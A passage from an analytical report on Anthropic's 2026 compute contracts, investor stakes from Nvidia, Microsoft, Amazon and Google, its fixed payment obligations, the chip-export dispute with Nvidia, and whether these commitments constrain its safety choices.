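Nvidia's stake in Anthropic is a small part of this exposure. The promised $10 billion equals about eight days of Nvidia's revenue in that quarter, and any shares it bought in the February round had more than doubled in value by May. Nvidia's investments totaled $99 billion in July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year earlier, Dina reports. About half was in private companies, whose shares are hard to sell quickly.

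Kress said Nvidia had put nearly $50 billion into leading AI developers. Subtracting the $30 billion for OpenAI leaves just under $20 billion for the other developers, enough to include the full $10 billion for Anthropic.

Microsoft could also lose twice, and it may have more at stake in this deal than Nvidia. If Anthropic failed, Microsoft would lose the value of its Anthropic shares and have to find new tenants for the capacity, probably at lower prices. The minimum commitment entitles Microsoft to payment but, as Zinner points out, doesn't guarantee that Anthropic will have the money.

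Regulators have worried about the combined effect of many such deals. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, warned G20 governments about "cross-investments" among AI companies (Richter, 2026). Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that opaque AI financing can make selloffs worse "as it is hard to know where risk resides". He was citing the Fed's estimate of more than $3 trillion in leases, contracts and guarantees at seven large companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). Nvidia's accounts don't show its stake in Anthropic separately, which is a small example of the opacity Barr described.

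Kress has called the arrangement a flywheel, while Burry calls it "overreaching". On the November 2026 earnings call, Kress, who was then also interim chief executive, explained Nvidia's investments by saying that some of its suppliers needed capital to expand production. She said Nvidia was also willing to help finance data centres for selected customers, but that it took "a lot of work to understand if those are the right types of investments". Activant Capital, an investment firm, defended Nvidia's financing of smaller cloud companies on the grounds that it keeps Nvidia from depending on a few giant customers that could force down its prices.

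These reasons explain Nvidia's investments in component makers and small clouds better than its investment in Anthropic, which is neither. Goldman suggested a motive that fits Anthropic better, which is that Nvidia wanted to secure demand for its GPUs as the large cloud companies developed their own chips. Anthropic relied heavily on Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs, so Nvidia had good reason to pay for a closer relationship.

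## How the deal changed Anthropic's dependence on its suppliers

Anthropic could depend on its suppliers because it needs one cloud company's data centres, one maker's chips or its investors' goodwill, or because it owes payments it can't reduce. The November 2025 deal gave it a third large cloud supplier and made it a bigger user of Nvidia chips. But Anthropic signed much larger contracts in 2026, and by the end of that year its fixed payments probably limited it more than any single supplier did.

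### Cloud companies

The main commitments below come from accounts by Sean, Zinner and Rijo of the S-1. SpaceXAI is the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, and Broadcom is a chip designer that supplies Google's TPUs.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Exit rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only for a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only for a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
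| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | For an unfixed serious breach, or by tranche for undelivered capacity |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | 90 days' notice by either side, from January and March 2027 |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion of equipment leases | Five years | Racks are collateral if Anthropic stops paying |

The minimum Anthropic must pay Microsoft is about 5% of Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments and 16% of its minimum payments to the three big cloud providers. So the deal gave Anthropic a fairly small alternative to Amazon and Google. When Anthropic expanded its Amazon contract in April 2026, it still called Amazon's cloud its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads".

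SpaceXAI could cause Anthropic more trouble at short notice. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its compute bill, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic didn't name the seller, but SpaceX received almost exactly that sum from its largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

Either Anthropic or SpaceX can use the 90-day exit, so SpaceX could take back the first block of capacity by early April 2027 and the rest by the end of May. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term, and SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily give the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. Some of the capacity that might replace SpaceX's depends on suppliers finding money, sites and permits, and Anthropic expects to pay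 for nearly all of that conditional capacity after September 2027.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its business from its orders (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Its response is Anthropic Direct, a programme in which it leases chips while partners provide the buildings and power. This makes Anthropic less dependent on cloud providers but more dependent on Broadcom.

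### Why the published totals differ

Press reports in autumn 2026 put Anthropic's total commitments at between $542 billion and $900.9 billion. The table of commitments in the first public S-1, dated 26 October, had blank totals, so reporters added up the contracts themselves and differed in which ones they included.

- **$542 billion to $567 billion (26 October):** Forlini added $417 billion of compute deals to $125 billion to $150 billion for later TPU capacity, but left out $125.2 billion of leases. She dates the $417 billion to a single day, 31 December 2025, which is probably a misreading of an accounting date.
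- **Up to $750 billion (26 October):** Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases and then added chip leases.
- **About $800 billion (28 October):** This is a rounded figure from Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.
- **$895.4 billion (2 November):** Anthropic published its own total in an amended filing. It covers purchases and leases, including leases that haven't started.
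- **$900.9 billion (10 November):** Another amendment raised the total slightly, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported.

About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's own $895.4 billion total comes from agreements that a party can end or that depend on conditions, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed price.

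The Microsoft minimum is much higher than the $30 billion announced in 2025. An earlier draft of the S-1 listed only $31 billion for Microsoft, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter of 21 October, so Anthropic may have enlarged the Azure contract in 2026. The two versions could also have counted the same contract differently.

### Chip makers

Most of Anthropic's dependence on Nvidia came from deals it signed after November 2025. In May 2026 it rented all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which had more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. By June the deal covered about 325,000 GPUs for $1.25 billion a month, and by October the two companies had raised the price to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered. The October price is more than five times the average monthly minimum Anthropic agreed to pay Microsoft.

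Rijo puts the capacity deals that rely on Nvidia GPUs at up to about $206 billion. That nearly equals SpaceXAI's $120.5 billion plus the $86 billion that Parekh lists for two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, so it probably excludes Microsoft. Including Microsoft would bring the total to about $251 billion, and the Azure contract would account for 18% of it.

Google's TPUs are at least as important. The Broadcom leases and the Google minimum total $282.5 billion, excluding the further TPU capacity planned for 2028 to 2031. Some of Google's share may pay for hosting and other services. Nvidia is also one of several suppliers when capacity is measured in power. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* lists up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity from Amazon and about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs from Google and Broadcom, compared with up to one gigawatt in the Nvidia announcement.

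Anthropic says it manages Trainium chips, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs "as a single, fungible pool". If the chips were fully interchangeable, Anthropic could replace any chip maker by moving work to another's chips. It has software that assigns jobs to different chips across its cloud providers, and says this software took "years of significant investment to build". That investment is a reason to believe the claim, but it also shows that moving work between chips is hard.

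In 2026, Anthropic said more modestly that several platforms let it "match workloads to the chips best suited for them". If some chips suit a job better than others, moving the job to a less suitable chip makes it slower or more expensive. Moving it can also lead to errors, like those the TPU compiler fault caused in 2025. The software can only move work to chips that are free, which is a serious limit when Anthropic is already paying extra for short-term capacity.

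The joint engineering with Nvidia could make the chips Anthropic uses less interchangeable. Each improvement that works only on Nvidia's systems makes switching away from them more expensive, and a future Nvidia chip designed around Claude would make it more expensive still. But Anthropic also works closely with Amazon on Trainium, and its new Amazon contract covers Trainium generations two to four. Anthropic seems to be getting tied to several chip makers, which leaves it better able to bargain than a company tied to one.

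### Fixed payments

Anthropic's customers have committed much less to it than it has committed to its suppliers. Kahn reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, equal to 4% of the minimum payments it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft. It has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

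Anthropic can pay its commitments in the short run. The $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 was slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Sean calculates that Anthropic's $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments, plus $14.8 billion of credit it could still draw, would cover that amount 2.1 times, not counting money from the share offering.

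The $69.8 billion may understate what Anthropic will spend. Cape Fear Advisors attributes about $45.8 billion to longer-term contracts and leases, and $4.3 billion to conditional or terminable agreements. The remaining $19.7 billion is roughly what SpaceXAI would charge up to the earliest dates Anthropic can leave those contracts. If Anthropic keeps that capacity for the full year, it could owe around $15 billion more.

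The later years look harder. Using the totals in the 10 November filing:

- $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030, minus $70.7 billion due in the first year, leaves $380.9 billion
- $380.9 billion ÷ 3.25 years ≈ $117 billion a year

That is 1.7 times Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter pace. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would pass $117 billion a year within two quarters. But Anthropic expects its growth to slow, and it has other costs.

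Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, according to EconoTimes. This is sensible, but its value depends on the quality of the forecasts, and a company whose revenue has grown tenfold a year may still underestimate how bad a bad year could be.

Anthropic could rent capacity for shorter periods, but at a high price. The June terms with SpaceX came to $15 billion a year for about 325,000 GPUs. Even if all of them were Grace Blackwell chips, they would need only about two-thirds of a gigawatt, so Anthropic was paying at least $22 billion per gigawatt per year. A six-year, $10 billion agreement for 133 megawatts of Vera Rubin capacity in Norway, reported by Forkast, works out at about $12.5 billion per gigawatt per year.

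Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a $974 million profit in the second, and blamed it partly on the cost of short-term computing capacity. Long contracts like Microsoft's therefore protect its margins while demand is strong, but could reduce them if demand falls.

### What the investors can control

Anthropic's suppliers have little formal power over it. According to Anthropic, its founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so a supplier could not outvote them even if it added voting shares to its nonvoting ones. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board.

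Anthropic's agreements also cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%. But each investor can waive its own cap, Zinner reports, so the caps offer Anthropic little protection compared with the investors' lack of voting rights.

The suppliers have more influence through the money they haven't yet provided. Google offers up to $20 billion more, depending partly on Anthropic's revenue and its compute agreements with third parties. Amazon offers up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches compute capacity milestones under their contracts. This gives Anthropic a financial reason to keep expanding with Amazon even if another supplier offers better chips.

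Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent. The notes carry 9% interest, which rises to 13% during a breach, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

Nvidia's and Microsoft's rights are much less clear. Anthropic filed five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google as exhibits to the S-1, but none with Nvidia or Microsoft. The two companies may have only ordinary shareholder rights, or they may have agreements that Anthropic didn't have to file. Their investments have no publicly known conditions like Amazon's milestones.

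A supplier can also have influence without a contractual right. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic took it offline within days of its release. Schneider (2026) wrote in *Emergency Pod* that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had apparently helped to trigger the restriction. If so, Amazon, Anthropic's primary cloud provider, contributed to the withdrawal of Anthropic's best product even though its shares were nonvoting.

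### The dispute over chip exports

Nvidia wants to sell AI chips to China, and Anthropic wants the US government to block those sales. The dispute is a test of whether Nvidia's investment made Anthropic more careful about what it said.

Anthropic and Nvidia had clashed before the deal. Nvidia criticised Anthropic in May 2025 for raising concerns about chip smuggling, according to The American Bazaar. That summer, Amodei accused Huang of an "outrageous lie" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*).

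In December 2025, a month after the deal, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips, which are less advanced than its newest ones, to Chinese customers. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Amodei said of the decision, "I think this is crazy," and called it "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*, 2026).

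Huang called Amodei's "nukes to North Korea" analogy for AI chips "lunacy" and argued that China already had the computing power for major AI development, according to NDTV's *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip Analogy*. Amodei held his position, writing in a policy statement on 27 July, "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China." At a White House lunch in September, Huang and other executives questioned him about his public warnings on AI, and he replied that it was important to be honest, according to *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026).

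Huang was still defending the sales in December. In remarks prepared for a congressional interview, he argued that restrictions would give the Chinese company Huawei a protected home market, as EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reported. But Arab News' *Nvidia chief admits chip smuggling to China* (2026) reported that he also acknowledged chip smuggling to China, which was part of what Anthropic had been saying.

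Nvidia's investment clearly didn't stop Anthropic from speaking out on this subject, and Nvidia reportedly committed to buy $10 billion of shares in the November offering despite the dispute. But this was a fairly easy test of Anthropic's independence, because export controls hold back its Chinese competitors and so serve its commercial interests as well as its principles. Nvidia also had little to lose in the short term, because H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the July quarter. Anthropic's independence would be easier to judge if it took a position that cost both companies money.

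### What this could mean for safety

Anthropic presents itself as willing to make sacrifices to make AI safe. It might, for example, delay a model that fails a safety test or slow its research if the risks grow. Neither choice would reduce its compute bill of $69.8 billion a year, or about $5.8 billion a month.

Anthropic could afford a short delay. Its cash and short-term investments would cover almost two years of payments at that rate if it had no other costs, and it would keep earning money from its existing models. A long slowdown would be much harder, because Anthropic has told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Amodei has meanwhile called for slower AI development across the industry.

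Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that the S-1 plays down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, Anthropic will slow down only if its competitors do too. Fixed bills are one possible reason, because they make slowing down alone more expensive. Another is that a company that slows down alone may lose customers to less careful competitors.

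Others see the growing number of suppliers as protection. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) raised the company's score for "compute independence" from 5.0 to 8.0 after details of the SpaceX deal became public. Forkast describes a portfolio in which no single political or supply failure could stop Claude from running. When it expanded its use of TPUs in October 2025, Anthropic said the extra compute would support more thorough testing and alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend.

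PitchBook's increase seems too generous because SpaceX can end the contract behind it on 90 days' notice. Having several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to pressure Anthropic over a safety decision, but each new long-term contract increases the total bill. The Azure agreement had both effects, but only slightly, since it made up 5% of the total.
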